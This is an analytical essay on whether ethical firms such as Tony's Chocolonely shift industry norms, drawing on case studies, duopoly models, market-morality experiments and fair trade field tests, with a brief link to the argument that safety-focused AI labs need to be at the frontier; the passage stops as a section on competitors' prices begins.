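# Do ethical firms that compete commercially change their industry's norms?

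## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Tony's Chocolonely is a Dutch chocolate company that pays cocoa farmers a higher price and aims to "make 100% slave-free the norm in chocolate", according to Pioneers Post's *New economy ‘influencers’* (2020). In 2019 Albert Heijn, the largest supermarket chain in the Netherlands, began buying the cocoa for its own Delicata chocolate through Tony's supply system. Tony's Open Chain, which runs the system, announced in its 2024/25 impact report that Albert Heijn will do the same for all its own-label products containing cocoa within three years.

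Many founders go into business to change an industry as well as to earn from it. The World Economic Forum's *Social enterprises can change entire industries. This is how* (2021) cites a survey in which 96% of Dutch social enterprises aimed to make other organisations act more sustainably, but this figure measures only intentions. Researchers in economics, management and sociology have tried to find out whether rivals then behave better or the newcomers come to resemble them.

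A values-led entrant is a firm that enters a market with a stated ethical aim and will give up some profit to pursue it. An incumbent is an established competitor that had made no such commitment when the entrant arrived. In *Greening Goliaths versus Emerging Davids*, Hockerts and Wüstenhagen (2009) call the entrants "Davids" and the incumbents "Goliaths", though their Davids are small by definition, while a values-led entrant may grow large.

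An industry norm is a practice that most firms in an industry follow and expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. By this definition, Tony's has won over some companies but has not yet changed the norm. New Food reports that 20 companies are in Tony's programme, including the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Together they buy about 27,000 tonnes of cocoa a year, by Tony's Open Chain's own count, out of a world harvest of more than four million tonnes.

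The question matters for artificial intelligence because of the frontier claim, that an AI developer devoted to safety can influence other developers only if its models are among the most capable in the world. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, gives the company's version of this claim. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier", and that commercial success gives Anthropic a greater impact on industry norms.

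### Possible results

The founders of such firms usually hope for substantive imitation, in which a rival adopts the costly practice itself. Albert Heijn's Delicata chocolate is a fair example. The company adopted sourcing principles that include a higher price for the farmer, traceable beans and long-term relationships with suppliers, all of which cost money.

In symbolic imitation, the rival adopts the label, wording or policy document without most of the costly practice. Large incumbents under pressure tend to begin with sustainability communication and accounting systems, which Hockerts and Wüstenhagen say rarely lead to more than gradual improvement. Farrell (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Responsible sourcing programmes of chocolate companies have failed the stress test*, that corporate commitments in the chocolate industry cannot deal with farmer poverty at all.

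Much real conduct falls between the two. When the food multinational Kraft wanted an ethical label, it chose the Rainforest Alliance, a certifier that did not then require the minimum prices, premiums, pre-financing and long-term contracts of fair trade. Eastlake (2026) reported in *Lindt hits 100% cocoa milestone amid Big Confectionery sustainability drive* that the Swiss chocolate maker Lindt & Sprüngli now buys only cocoa certified by the Rainforest Alliance. Albert Heijn had reached full certification by 2016, and its sourcing director, Jeroen Hirdes, told Tony's Open Chain that certification alone "wasn't driving enough real change". A certificate is some evidence of practice, but how much depends on what the certifier demands and what compliance costs.

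Instead of changing its industry, an ethical firm may move toward ordinary commercial practice over time, which is called mission drift. Critics describe similar changes in whole markets. In organic food, conventionalisation means that organic farming comes to resemble the conventional farming it set out to replace. In fair trade, co-optation means that established firms join an ethical scheme and weaken its standard.

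The entrant may also survive in a niche without changing how other firms behave. Some founders prefer this because they fear that growth would force them to lower their standards. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen also point to a commercial motive. An incumbent can easily outspend a small pioneer on research and distribution, so the pioneer is safer in a market too small to attract one.

Rivals may also change because the law changes, and the entrant may have helped write the law. In that case, the entrant has affected its rivals even though they did not copy it.

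Several of these results can happen at once, even inside one company. For some years Albert Heijn used Tony's cocoa in Delicata but not in the rest of its range, so a researcher would have found imitation in the chocolate bars but not in the chocolate sprinkles. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen describe a longer sequence in which idealists launch the product and premium incumbents respond with small additions to their ranges. More businesslike start-ups, often with professional investors, then enlarge the niche, until the mass-market brands arrive and look for ways to cut costs. This last step brings the ethical product to the most people but also creates the strongest pressure to lower the criteria, so wide imitation and a weaker standard tend to come together.

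### How an entrant could move its rivals

The most direct way for an ethical firm to change its industry is to take customers. An incumbent that loses sales, or sees buyers paying a premium to someone else, has a commercial reason to offer something similar. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen give the example of electricity, where the major utilities all launched some kind of green tariff. But the effect is limited, because a utility can sell a green tariff to the customers who want one and run the rest of its business as before.

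Competition for staff works in much the same way. The World Economic Forum article describes social enterprises as "raising the desirable", which means making an ethical business model more appealing to employees and investors as well as to consumers. If skilled people would rather work for the entrant, a rival must improve its conduct or pay more to keep them. This probably matters most in industries where a firm's success depends on a few people with rare skills.

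An entrant can also show that a practice is affordable. Incumbents often object that a better practice would ruin them, and a firm that follows the practice and stays in business is evidence against that objection. Tony's makes a broader argument. Grylls (2026), in *Tony's Chocolonely*, reports the company's view that the high cocoa prices of recent years show that the industry can afford to do better. This inference is weak because a rise in the world price affects every manufacturer and puts none at a disadvantage, whereas rivals can undercut a company that pays more by itself. Albert Heijn's experience is better evidence. Hirdes says that the model had to be financially viable, and that a new way of structuring the costs allowed Albert Heijn to commit all its own-label cocoa.

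Some entrants go further and set a standard that others can adopt. Tony's opened its sourcing model to other companies in 2019. Its general manager, Rianne van Doeveren, told New Food that the principle was for chocolate makers to compete on the shelf but collaborate on cocoa. Fairphone, a Dutch maker of ethical smartphones, started the Fair Cobalt Alliance to do something similar for cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A ready-made standard saves rivals from having to develop their own, and *Social Enterprise Referents* (2024) adds that a social enterprise can bridge conflicting interests in a field that has no established model. Incumbents also have reason to want a standard, because they lack the entrant's reputation and need another way to show that their practices are ethical. But according to Hockerts and Wüstenhagen, once incumbents have a standard they prefer to keep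 it fixed, while the pioneers want to keep raising it.

The last route is through lawmakers, who can see from a working business what a rule could require. Government matters more in these markets than in most because the maker of a harmful product does not pay for the harm. This makes the better product look expensive by comparison, and a tax or regulation can close the gap. Laws also apply to firms that customers and employees will never shame into changing. Tony's Open Chain complains of delays and rollbacks in European Union rules on human rights and the environment, and calls on legislators to make sure that laggards do not benefit from these setbacks.

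### Why cause is hard to show

To say that an entrant changed its rivals is to claim that they would have acted differently had it never existed, which nobody can observe. The effect is uncertain even at Albert Heijn, which looks like about as clear a case as one could find, with a named rival, a dated decision and a contract. When Tony's Open Chain asked Hirdes how the partnership had influenced the chain's wider strategy, he replied, "It was already part of our strategy to take steps like this". Tony's was the programme that best matched the chain's plans at the time. Without it, Albert Heijn might well have chosen another programme, perhaps a weaker one, and perhaps some years later. The difference Tony's made could therefore be large or close to nothing.

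Often the same cause produces both the ethical entrant and the change in its rivals. Georgallis and Lee (2020), in *Toward a theory of entry in moral markets*, study sectors that exist to offer commercial solutions to social and environmental problems. Social movements discredit the old practice, raise demand for the new one and win favourable regulation, which makes the market more attractive to both start-ups and established firms. In one of their examples, a coalition of campaign groups enlisted the corporate customers of Staples, the leading American office-supplies retailer. Several universities and more than 30 large companies then promised to stop using paper from old-growth forests, and a market for recycled paper grew. Advocacy groups did comparable work for solar power in the United States, running awareness campaigns and pushing for regulatory reform, according to the business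 school IESE.

Georgallis and Lee also predict that firms whose identity is opposed to the new market, such as fossil-fuel companies in the case of solar power, are more likely to enter it than firms with no connection to it, because activists' attacks bring the market to their managers' attention. They do not test this prediction. If it is right, the incumbents that change will often be the ones that activists had singled out, and a researcher who studies only the ethical firm and its competitors will credit that firm with changes the activists brought about.

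According to Fortune, the Dutch journalist Teun van de Keuken turned himself in to the authorities in 2003 as a "chocolate criminal" for buying a product that relied on exploitation, and the chocolate brand followed in 2005. The publicity from his campaign might have influenced Dutch shoppers and supermarkets even if the company had never existed.

A company that closes after two years leaves fewer reports and interviews than one that lasts twenty, and it seldom becomes a case study. If a hundred ethical firms enter various markets and rivals respond to three of them, a literature based on those three will suggest that rivals usually respond. Loohuis et al. (2012), in *Social Entrepreneurs by Chance*, warn of a related bias in accounts that explain outcomes by the efforts of individual entrepreneurs. Westman (2022), in *Market transformations as collaborative change*, observes that optimistic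 writing on the subject rests on an assumption that entrepreneurs can overhaul markets through competition.

The research on incumbents consists largely of case studies. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen called the evidence available to them anecdotal, but there is far more of it now. In *Incumbent firms in sustainability transitions*, Kungl (2025) reviewed 175 case studies of incumbents in high-emission industries such as energy, transport and food, and described their influence on the shift to sustainability as diverse and often ambivalent. Case studies are good at showing how a rival came to respond, but they cannot show how often rivals respond or what they would have done anyway.

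The industry might even have done better without the ethical entrants. Spicer, Kay and Ganz (2019) see little evidence that social enterprise solves social problems, and they argue that it encroaches on political strategies that do, such as community organising. If the people who start ethical companies would otherwise have campaigned for a law, and the law would have passed, then their decision to go into business left the industry worse off. This is as hard to prove as the claim that the entrants improved the industry, because both depend on what would have happened without them.

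### What a good test needs

A good test needs a comparison group of similar incumbents that did not face the entrant. Suppose that incumbents in one country raise the share of cocoa they buy at a living-income price from 5% to 20% in the ten years after a values-led entrant arrives, while the share in a similar country without the entrant rises from 5% to 15%. The best estimate of the entrant's effect is then 5 percentage points, the difference between the 15-point rise with the entrant and the 10-point rise without it.

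Even this calculation can overstate or understate the entrant's effect. Entrants probably choose to open where demand for ethical goods is already growing, which makes their effect look larger than it is. But large food companies sell in both countries, so if fear of the entrant leads one of them to adopt a new global policy, the figures rise in both countries and the comparison does not show the effect.

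The test also has to measure practice. Researchers can easily count sustainability reports, codes of conduct and certificates, but a firm that imitates only symbolically produces these too. Farm-gate prices, wages and inspectors' findings are harder to collect and harder to fake. If only the wording is on record, a researcher can show that rivals copied it but not that they changed their practice.

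The study period must also be long. Tony's began selling chocolate in 2005, Albert Heijn made its first commitment in 2018, and the chain has not yet extended it to all its own-label cocoa. A study that stopped after ten years would have ended before that first commitment. A long period also includes bad years, when a commitment costs the most to keep. Cocoa prices fell steeply in 2026, and farm-gate prices in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire fell with them, as Grylls reported. When these prices fall, a company that has promised farmers a living-income price must cover a larger gap from its own funds, while its rivals pay less for their beans.

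## What economic models predict when an ethical firm enters a market

Economists can solve a model of a market with and without an ethical entrant and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun the Dutch chocolate market without Tony's. The answer holds only if firms and customers behave as the model assumes. Economists have made very different assumptions, and their answers also vary widely.

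### Customers on a line

*The Socially Responsible Choice in a Duopolistic Market* (Becchetti, Palestini and colleagues, 2013) presents the model that fits the question most closely. In it, a non-profit enters a market where a profit-maximising firm was the only seller. The motivating example is fair trade, in which non-profit importers entered food and textile markets that ordinary companies already supplied.

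Customers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to their ethical concern. Someone at 0 does not care how a firm makes its product, and someone at 1 wants the highest standard. Each firm chooses a standard on the same line. A customer who buys from a firm below her own standard feels discomfort, equal in the simplest version to f times the gap. Buying above her standard causes no discomfort. Everyone buys one unit.

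A basic product costs w to make, and a product of standard a costs w(1 + a). The entrant adds a margin s to the basic cost and spends all of it on ethical practice, so its price, PB = w(1 + s), equals its cost. Becchetti and colleagues give the entrant the highest standard, s = 1, and so a price of 2w. The incumbent then chooses its price, PA, and its standard, a. It cannot charge more than 2w, because buyers can get the most ethical product at that price.

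A customer at a point x above a compares PA + f(x − a) with 2w and takes whichever is lower. The incumbent therefore keeps everyone up to the point

x* = a + (2w − PA)/f.

It can win more customers by cutting its price or by raising its standard, and both reduce what it earns on each sale.

The model also includes "ethical capital", a stock of benefits such as reputation and staff loyalty. Each unit adds α to the incumbent's profit, and the stock decays at rate δ. The stock grows with the average of the two firms' standards, so the incumbent benefits from the entrant's good conduct even without copying it.

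When discomfort is proportional to the gap, Becchetti and colleagues report no imitation. The incumbent stays at 0, charges 3w/2 and leaves the concerned customers to the entrant. They do find imitation when discomfort grows with the square of the gap, so that a large gap bothers people far more than a small one. The incumbent then imitates in part if

α/(2(ρ + δ)) < w < 4f/3,

where ρ is the rate at which it discounts future profit. The left-hand term is the present value of the ethical capital gained by raising the standard, and w is what raising it costs on each unit sold. Partial imitation therefore occurs when ethics costs more than it returns in ethical capital, but not too much compared with customers' discomfort.

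If ethical capital is worth more than w, the incumbent may fully imitate the ethical firm. But it would then charge 2w for a product that costs 2w, so all its profit would come from ethical capital, which few large companies could justify to their shareholders.

### A simplified example

A numerical example without ethical capital makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a basic product costs 1 to produce and each full unit of ethical standard adds another 1. The entrant sells standard 1 at a price of 2. A customer at x who buys a lower standard a suffers a loss of t(x − a).

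When t = 2, customers care a good deal, and an incumbent that copies nothing earns the most by charging 1.50. The customer at 0.25 is then indifferent, because 1.50 plus a discomfort of 0.50 equals the entrant's price. The incumbent keeps a quarter of the customers and makes 0.50 on each, for a profit of 0.125.

The incumbent's best reply, however, is to set a standard of 0.5 and a price of 2, or slightly below 2 to break the tie. Each unit now costs 1.50, so the margin is still 0.50, but the incumbent keeps half the customers and earns 0.25. With a higher standard, it would keep more customers but earn less overall. At 0.7, for instance, it would keep 70% of customers but make only 0.30 on each, for a profit of 0.21.

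With t = 0.5, the incumbent copies none of the entrant's standard, charges 1.50 and keeps every customer, so the entrant sells nothing. Even the most concerned customer loses only 0.50 from the lack of a standard, and the incumbent's lower price makes up for that. The incumbent earns 0.50, compared with at most 0.28 if it adopted a standard of 0.5.

The incumbent copies nothing until t exceeds 1, the point where customers mind a missing unit of ethics exactly as much as it costs to supply. It then copies half, and no more however much customers care, because the entrant's price limits what the incumbent can charge.

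This differs from the published result for proportional discomfort. In their proof, Becchetti and colleagues compare only the two ends of the line, 0 and 1. They leave out the case where the incumbent matches the entrant's price and chooses a standard in between, which earns it more than copying nothing whenever f is greater than w. With squared discomfort, the example agrees with their condition. The incumbent begins to imitate once t passes 0.75, and at t = 2 it chooses a standard of about 0.31.

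Imitation in these examples is partial at most, and it depends on how much customers care. *The dynamics of Fair Trade as a mixed-form market*, a survey of such models, also describes imitation as "necessarily partial" for an incumbent that continues to maximise profit.

Imitation also depends on what customers can see. A fair trade banana looks like any other, so the buyer has to trust the seller about how the grower was paid. If customers in the example believed every claim on the packet, an incumbent could claim a standard of 0.5, spend nothing on it and earn 0.50, twice as much as an honest imitator. The incumbent would also have no reason to raise its standard if customers believed none of these claims. In fair trade, according to the same survey, the pioneers' non-profit status first reassured buyers, and independent labels later allowed ordinary companies to offer a similar assurance.

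### Whether the incumbent needed the entrant

Becchetti and colleagues also solve the model without the entrant. If customers care enough and would pay enough, a monopolist that knows this chooses the highest standard on its own. In that case, the entrant's arrival leads the incumbent to lower its standard.

Suppose t = 2 in the simplified example and customers would pay up to 5. Alone, the incumbent would sell standard 1 to everyone at a price of 5 and earn 3. Once the entrant offers the same standard at a price of 2, the incumbent can no longer recover the cost of that standard and lowers its own to 0.5. The average standard of what people buy falls from 1 to 0.75, but they now pay 2 instead of 5. Becchetti and colleagues likewise find that customers are better off after entry, even where total ethical provision falls.

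In this example, the incumbent imitates the entrant's higher standard, as founders hope, only if it had underestimated how much its customers care about ethics. Becchetti and colleagues accept that an entrant may reveal what customers want, and they describe their results, which assume full knowledge, as a lower bound on the entrant's influence.

An incumbent might also wait because ethical products usually earn low margins and a large company has to spend heavily to convince sceptical buyers. According to *The dynamics of Fair Trade as a mixed-form market*, the incumbent therefore has no incentive to make buyers more concerned about ethics, even if it knows its customers perfectly. A pioneer does raise their concern, and if that concern grows as people get used to buying ethical products, the incumbent imitates more aggressively to slow the pioneer's growth. This fits the order of events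 in fair trade, though campaigners may have raised the concern rather than the pioneer.

### How competition can lower standards

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Shleifer assumes that owners want to behave ethically and will give up more profit to do so when they are richer. If one shoe manufacturer hires children, its costs fall and it cuts its prices. Its competitors then earn less and will give up less profit to behave ethically. Some hire children themselves or close, so the practice can spread without any owner becoming greedier.

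The argument applies most directly to the values-led entrant, which has higher costs. But an entrant that sells at cost also reduces the incumbents' profits, which could make them less willing to pay for good conduct. Shleifer expects moral pressure to work better on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand generates them. He supports the argument with examples, including bribery and manipulated company accounts, but does not measure how much of the misconduct competition caused. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour.

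*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023), however, finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by moving into niches.

The entrant's own standard may also fall. Becchetti and colleagues assume it stays fixed at 1, but a real fair trade company can lower its standard when ordinary companies begin to sell fair trade goods. If the two end up offering the same standard, customers choose on price, and price competition removes the margin that paid for the farmers' premium. The fair trade company can avoid this by competing on something else, such as the flavour of its chocolate, but keeping its standard then depends on customers liking the product.

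Labels also compete with each other. In Martin's (2017) model, from *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* and based on joint research with Anthony Heyes, campaigning organisations design labels and companies choose which to adopt. Competition among a fixed number of labels raises standards, but new labels lower them because each organisation has to make its label more attractive to companies. With enough labels, standards settle where companies would have set them if customers could trust the companies' own claims. Kraft's choice of the Rainforest Alliance over fair trade is the kind of decision that gives certifiers an incentive to appeal to companies.

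In another of Martin's models, which applies more directly to an ethical entrant, firms use social responsibility partly to differentiate themselves. When one firm has a manager who cares about responsibility for its own sake, its competitor takes on less social responsibility, because the ethical firm already holds that position in the market and the competitor gains less by moving toward it. Competition between the two also weakens, which raises profits, so shareholders who care only about money may deliberately appoint a moral manager.

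An incumbent can use responsibility to keep newcomers out. In *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017) let each firm commit in advance to giving some weight to its customers' gains as well as to its profit. A firm that commits produces more, and its rivals respond by producing less. Every firm has this incentive, so they all commit and all earn less profit. By their formula, two firms would each give customers' gains a weight of about 0.22 and earn 0.086, instead of the 0.111 each would earn if neither committed. With ten firms, the weight falls to about 0.09.

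A monopolist in their model has no reason to be responsible unless a competitor might enter. If entry is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the monopolist commits to just enough responsibility to make entry unprofitable. A researcher would see the incumbent improve without any entrant, even though the threat of entry caused the improvement.

In this model, responsibility means only producing more and charging less, so it has little to do with cocoa farmers' incomes. The model does fit Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's example of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. In 2012 the company set up a unit for the poorest countries and rewarded it for sales volume instead of profit. Prices there fell, and other drug companies followed.

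### Whether the strength of competition matters

The main result of *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) is that a firm chooses the same ethical standard however strong the competition is. The paper disputes the common belief that fierce competition weakens ethics.

Suppose a better standard adds 20 cents to the cost of a bar of chocolate, and customers value the improvement at 15 cents. If the firm adopts the standard and raises its price by 15 cents, customers are as satisfied as before, so sales do not change and the firm earns 5 cents less per bar. It will do this if its owner values the improvement at more than 5 cents a bar. This decision does not depend on the number of competitors or their prices.

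Stronger competition raises the cost of scruples by making customers leave more readily, but lowers it by shrinking the profit on each customer lost. Under Dewatripont and Tirole's assumptions, these two effects cancel out. This requires that the owner's concern about harm and the cost of good conduct both rise in proportion to the amount sold, and that the firm is free to change its price.

This result implies that a new ethical competitor changes the incumbent's standard only if it changes the incumbent's costs, its owner's values, or what its customers, staff and investors want. Becchetti and colleagues reach a different answer because customers in their model differ in how much they care about ethics, and the incumbent's standard determines which customers it keeps.

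The result also fails when firms cannot cut their prices, as is the case for firms that only break even. Dewatripont and Tirole consider markets where misconduct attracts customers, as when a doctor prescribes opioids too freely. Under intense competition, every supplier in such a market adopts the standard of the least ethical profit-making firm. Non-profits can all behave perfectly until a single profit-making firm enters their market, after which they all converge on its standard. The non-profits have no effect on the newcomer's standard.

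As support, Dewatripont and Tirole cite research by Arnould and colleagues (2005) on American hospitals. Non-profit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to net income when setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them. This fits the prediction, though it concerns how hospitals treated managers, not patients.

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, argue that competition can limit ethical firms even in markets where customers prefer ethical goods. An owner who must break even can act on personal values only as far as the profit margin allows. As competition removes that margin, the owner's values can stop influencing the firm, leaving only the customers' values to do so. They add that people may express only part of their values when they shop, so even ethical customers may get a lower standard than they believe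 in. They also note that a standard may be poor even if competition leaves it unchanged.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

Much of what the models predict depends on whether customers will pay more for a better standard than it costs to meet. Researchers can check this fairly well by estimating the cost from company accounts and farm-gate prices, and by measuring what people will pay in experiments with real money.

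How concern is distributed among customers matters as much as its average level. Becchetti and colleagues assume an even distribution, yet they quote surveys from 30 countries in the 1980s in which about 45% of people would not pay extra for environmentally responsible products. If 45% of customers in the simplified example are at 0 and the rest are spread evenly along the line, the incumbent's best standard at t = 2 falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, because it can profit from the indifferent customers and has little reason to pursue the others. Large incumbents in mass markets probably face a distribution closer to this one than to an even one.

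The entrant's price also affects the incumbent's standard. If the entrant in the example charged 2.40 instead of 2, the incumbent would raise its standard to 0.7 because it could then charge more. An ethical firm that charges as little as possible reaches more customers but leaves its competitors less money to spend on improving. Researchers can check whether the entrant sells at cost by comparing its public prices with its costs.

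Researchers can use profit margins to help judge whether firms can afford scruples, and auditors can test whether a label reflects real practice. An owner's private values are much harder to observe, because a firm may make the same improvements out of conviction or for profit. It is equally hard to establish what the incumbent knew about its customers before the entrant came, because companies seldom publish the market research that would help to show this.

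## What experiments show about scruples in markets

Economists who model an ethical market have to assume how much profit an owner will give up and how much customers care. Experimenters can measure both, at least on a small scale, by letting people earn real money at someone else's expense. They can also change one feature of a market and leave the rest alone.

### Mice and money

In the best-known of these experiments, Falk and Szech (2013) asked people in Bonn to choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from laboratory research and would otherwise have died. Participants watched a video of mice suffocating in poison gas. The instructions, quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), told each participant that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care". The researchers bought and looked after every mouse that participants saved.

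In one experiment, some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they agreed. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir report in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020) that 57 of the 124 people who decided alone (46%) took the money. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72%) accepted 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, sellers asked only 5 euros, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). The researchers found no similar effect when people traded credit at a local shop.

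Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that people feel less responsible when they share a decision, that seeing others trade makes trading seem acceptable, and that bargaining distracts people from the mouse. The low price in the larger market is weak evidence for this, because buyers there can deal with the sellers who care least, so the price can fall even if nobody's values change.

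The higher figure for pairs than for individuals could come from bargaining or from repetition. People who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted each seller's lowest price in any round.

Bartling and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 666 students in Zurich. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. If participants took up to 20 francs for themselves and a partner, the researchers did not make the donation. In a separate survey, 61 of 62 people expected others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.

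Some participants bargained over the 20 francs, and others decided alone how much they would need to receive. Half of each group did this once and half did it ten times. The table gives the share who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared the top left cell of this table with the bottom right. Bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and the gap of about five points after ten rounds could easily be due to chance. Repetition made a large difference with or without bargaining.

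The participants' scruples did not weaken steadily over the ten rounds. Among those who decided alone ten times, 41 of 98 named the same price every time, and their choices matched those of people who decided once. The other 57 raised and lowered their prices. Nine in ten of them accepted 10 francs or less at some point, but only 42% did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

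A company also decides repeatedly whether to keep its standard, so this result may be more relevant to mission drift than to markets themselves. But the students were accountable only to themselves. A company may have published a commitment or signed a contract that makes it harder to lower its standard, and it may also have shareholders who want the standard lowered.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

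Researchers can test the same idea with very different tasks, and the choice of task may determine what they find. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore invited research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs online at the same time and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them.

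In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could lie. Everyone earned 10 pence for each reported answer, but those in the competitive version earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival. In another, participants moved sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. The competitive version offered £10 to whoever had positioned the most sliders in a group of 25.

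Across all the designs, competition worsened behaviour by about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive groups would behave worse than a random person from the other groups about 52 times in 100. The estimate may be slightly too high, because in four designs people dropped out of the competitive and ordinary versions at different rates. Without those four, the effect falls to between 0.06 and 0.07.

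The effect of competition varied across designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, roughly twice the average effect. By these figures, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, even if each experiment had unlimited participants. A single experiment, such as the one with mice, is therefore a poor guide to the effect of competition in general.

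The average does not support a strong version of Shleifer's argument that competition drives out ethical conduct, but it hardly tests the mechanism he described. About half the designs measured cheating, and most of the others measured gifts to charity or to other participants. Unlike Shleifer's shoe manufacturers, no participant risked going out of business.

### Markets with a harmless product

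Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied a situation closer to that of an ethical firm. Sellers in their laboratory market could make a product cheaply and harm someone outside the trade, or spend more to reduce the harm.

Many Swiss participants avoided the harm. Sellers kept offering the more responsible product, and buyers kept paying extra for it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartling and Weber (2013) report that this behavior generally persisted when more sellers competed and when buyers had limited information. Some sellers probably cared about the harm themselves, since poorly informed buyers could not easily reward them for avoiding it.

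The pattern has held up in later work. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful repeat of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, a 2019 study by a team that again included Bartling. It made little difference whether the harm fell on one person or was spread thinly over many. When Bartling, Valero and Weber raised buyers' incomes in a similar market, the share of responsible purchases rose, which fits Shleifer's more hopeful prediction about richer societies. However, the level of responsibility differed widely between countries.

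These experiments make it plausible that an ethical firm can survive among cheaper rivals. They do not show that its presence changes the rivals, because the researchers did not compare markets with and without a committed ethical seller. An experimenter could start several markets with ordinary sellers, then give half of them an additional seller who must always offer the harmless product, and compare how the ordinary sellers behave in the two groups.

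### "If I don't, someone else will"

If a seller turns down a profitable but harmful deal, a competitor may take it. The harm then happens anyway, and the seller has given up the profit without preventing it. Economists call this argument the replacement excuse when people use it to justify a selfish choice. Arms dealers and cocoa buyers could both use it, and some AI developers similarly reason that others would build the technology if they did not.

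In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments to test whether people act selfishly on the excuse that someone else would do so if they didn't. They varied whether another person could take the selfish action instead, and looked both at actions that a social norm clearly condemned and at actions on which no norm existed. In the 2017 version of the paper, people did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the action, but when no norm existed they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could replace them.

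The published version concludes more cautiously that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. If the earlier reading is right, an ethical firm could do more good by helping to make a practice unacceptable than by refusing to take part in it. A cocoa buyer who thinks low farm-gate prices are normal business can tell himself that another buyer would pay no more. This would persuade him less if his colleagues regarded such prices as exploitation. But the experiments relied on norms that participants already held, so they do not show that one firm can create a norm.

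The excuse that someone else will do the harm anyway may also be true. Holzmann (2026) ran an experiment in which one consumer could take up what another had given up, and the total harm rose. The evidence suggests that it rose because consumers actually replaced each other, rather than because they behaved worse when they expected to be replaced. The prospect of replacement also did not increase participants' support for a carbon price, which would have bound everyone. Support fell by five percentage points when the revenue went into the general state budget.

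This gives a values-led entrant a reason to care what its rivals do. If it stops buying beans from farms that use child labour and another company buys them at the same price, the entrant has a cleaner supply chain but the children are no better off.

### Fair trade labels in real shops

Unlike laboratory participants, shoppers usually do not know that researchers are watching them. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, tested what shoppers would pay for ethical coffee in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain in 2008 and 2009. The experiment used the two best-selling fair trade coffees in the self-service bins, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99.

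In the first test, each store put a fair trade label on both coffees for four weeks and, for another four, a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. The researchers paired similar stores and randomly chose which store in each pair began with the fair trade label. Any extra sales would come from the label's meaning rather than its bright colours. Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the fair trade label, rising about 13% for the blend and 8% for the French roast.

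The second test raised both prices by a dollar, with a sign explaining that the higher price supported fair trade. Sales of the French roast barely moved, although the researchers estimated that a price change of this size without the fair trade message would previously have changed them by roughly 30%. But sales of the blend fell by 30%, and sales of the only other coffee at $10.99 rose by about 16%.

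The French roast result is less certain than it sounds, because its margin of error includes a fall of about 13%. The past estimates also come from special offers, when shoppers may stock up. Even so, the two coffees seem to have had different kinds of customer, as Becchetti and colleagues assume in their model. When the researchers wrote up their results, a few years after the tests, the fair trade premium for coffee farmers was 20 cents a pound. An extra dollar from French roast drinkers would cover that several times over. Buyers of the blend would not pay the extra dollar, though some might have paid a smaller increase.

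Shoppers in other stores might behave differently. The chain charged relatively high prices and was known for supporting organic farming, and in a survey 90% of its shoppers could identify the fair trade label. In national surveys at about that time, 23% and 39% of respondents recognized it. But the researchers raised prices during a severe recession, when shoppers had more reason than usual to choose the cheaper coffee.

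The tests measured shoppers' response over a few weeks, during which the other coffees kept their usual labels and nobody tried to win the customers back. When the French roast carried the fair trade label, sales of a darker French roast without the label fell by about 9%. The same company supplied both, but a competing supplier would have had some reason to win those customers back and might have sought a label of its own.

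Hainmueller and colleagues think that part of the extra demand was new, but total coffee sales from the bins rose by only 1.6%, which could be chance. If every supplier adopted the label, they could not all expect the first one's 10% gain. A late imitator would mostly win back customers it had lost, and whether that justified paying farmers more would depend on how many had left and how long they stayed away.

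## Measured effects on competitors' prices, wages and quality

A coffee supplier that loses customers to a fair trade label has a reason to respond, but only its later prices and practices are evidence of whether it did. Economists have studied such responses mainly in American industries where each town or region is nearly a separate market, such as hospitals, nursing homes and banking. Nonprofits and customer-owned firms are common in some of these markets and rare in others, so researchers can compare commercial firms that compete with them to commercial firms that do not.

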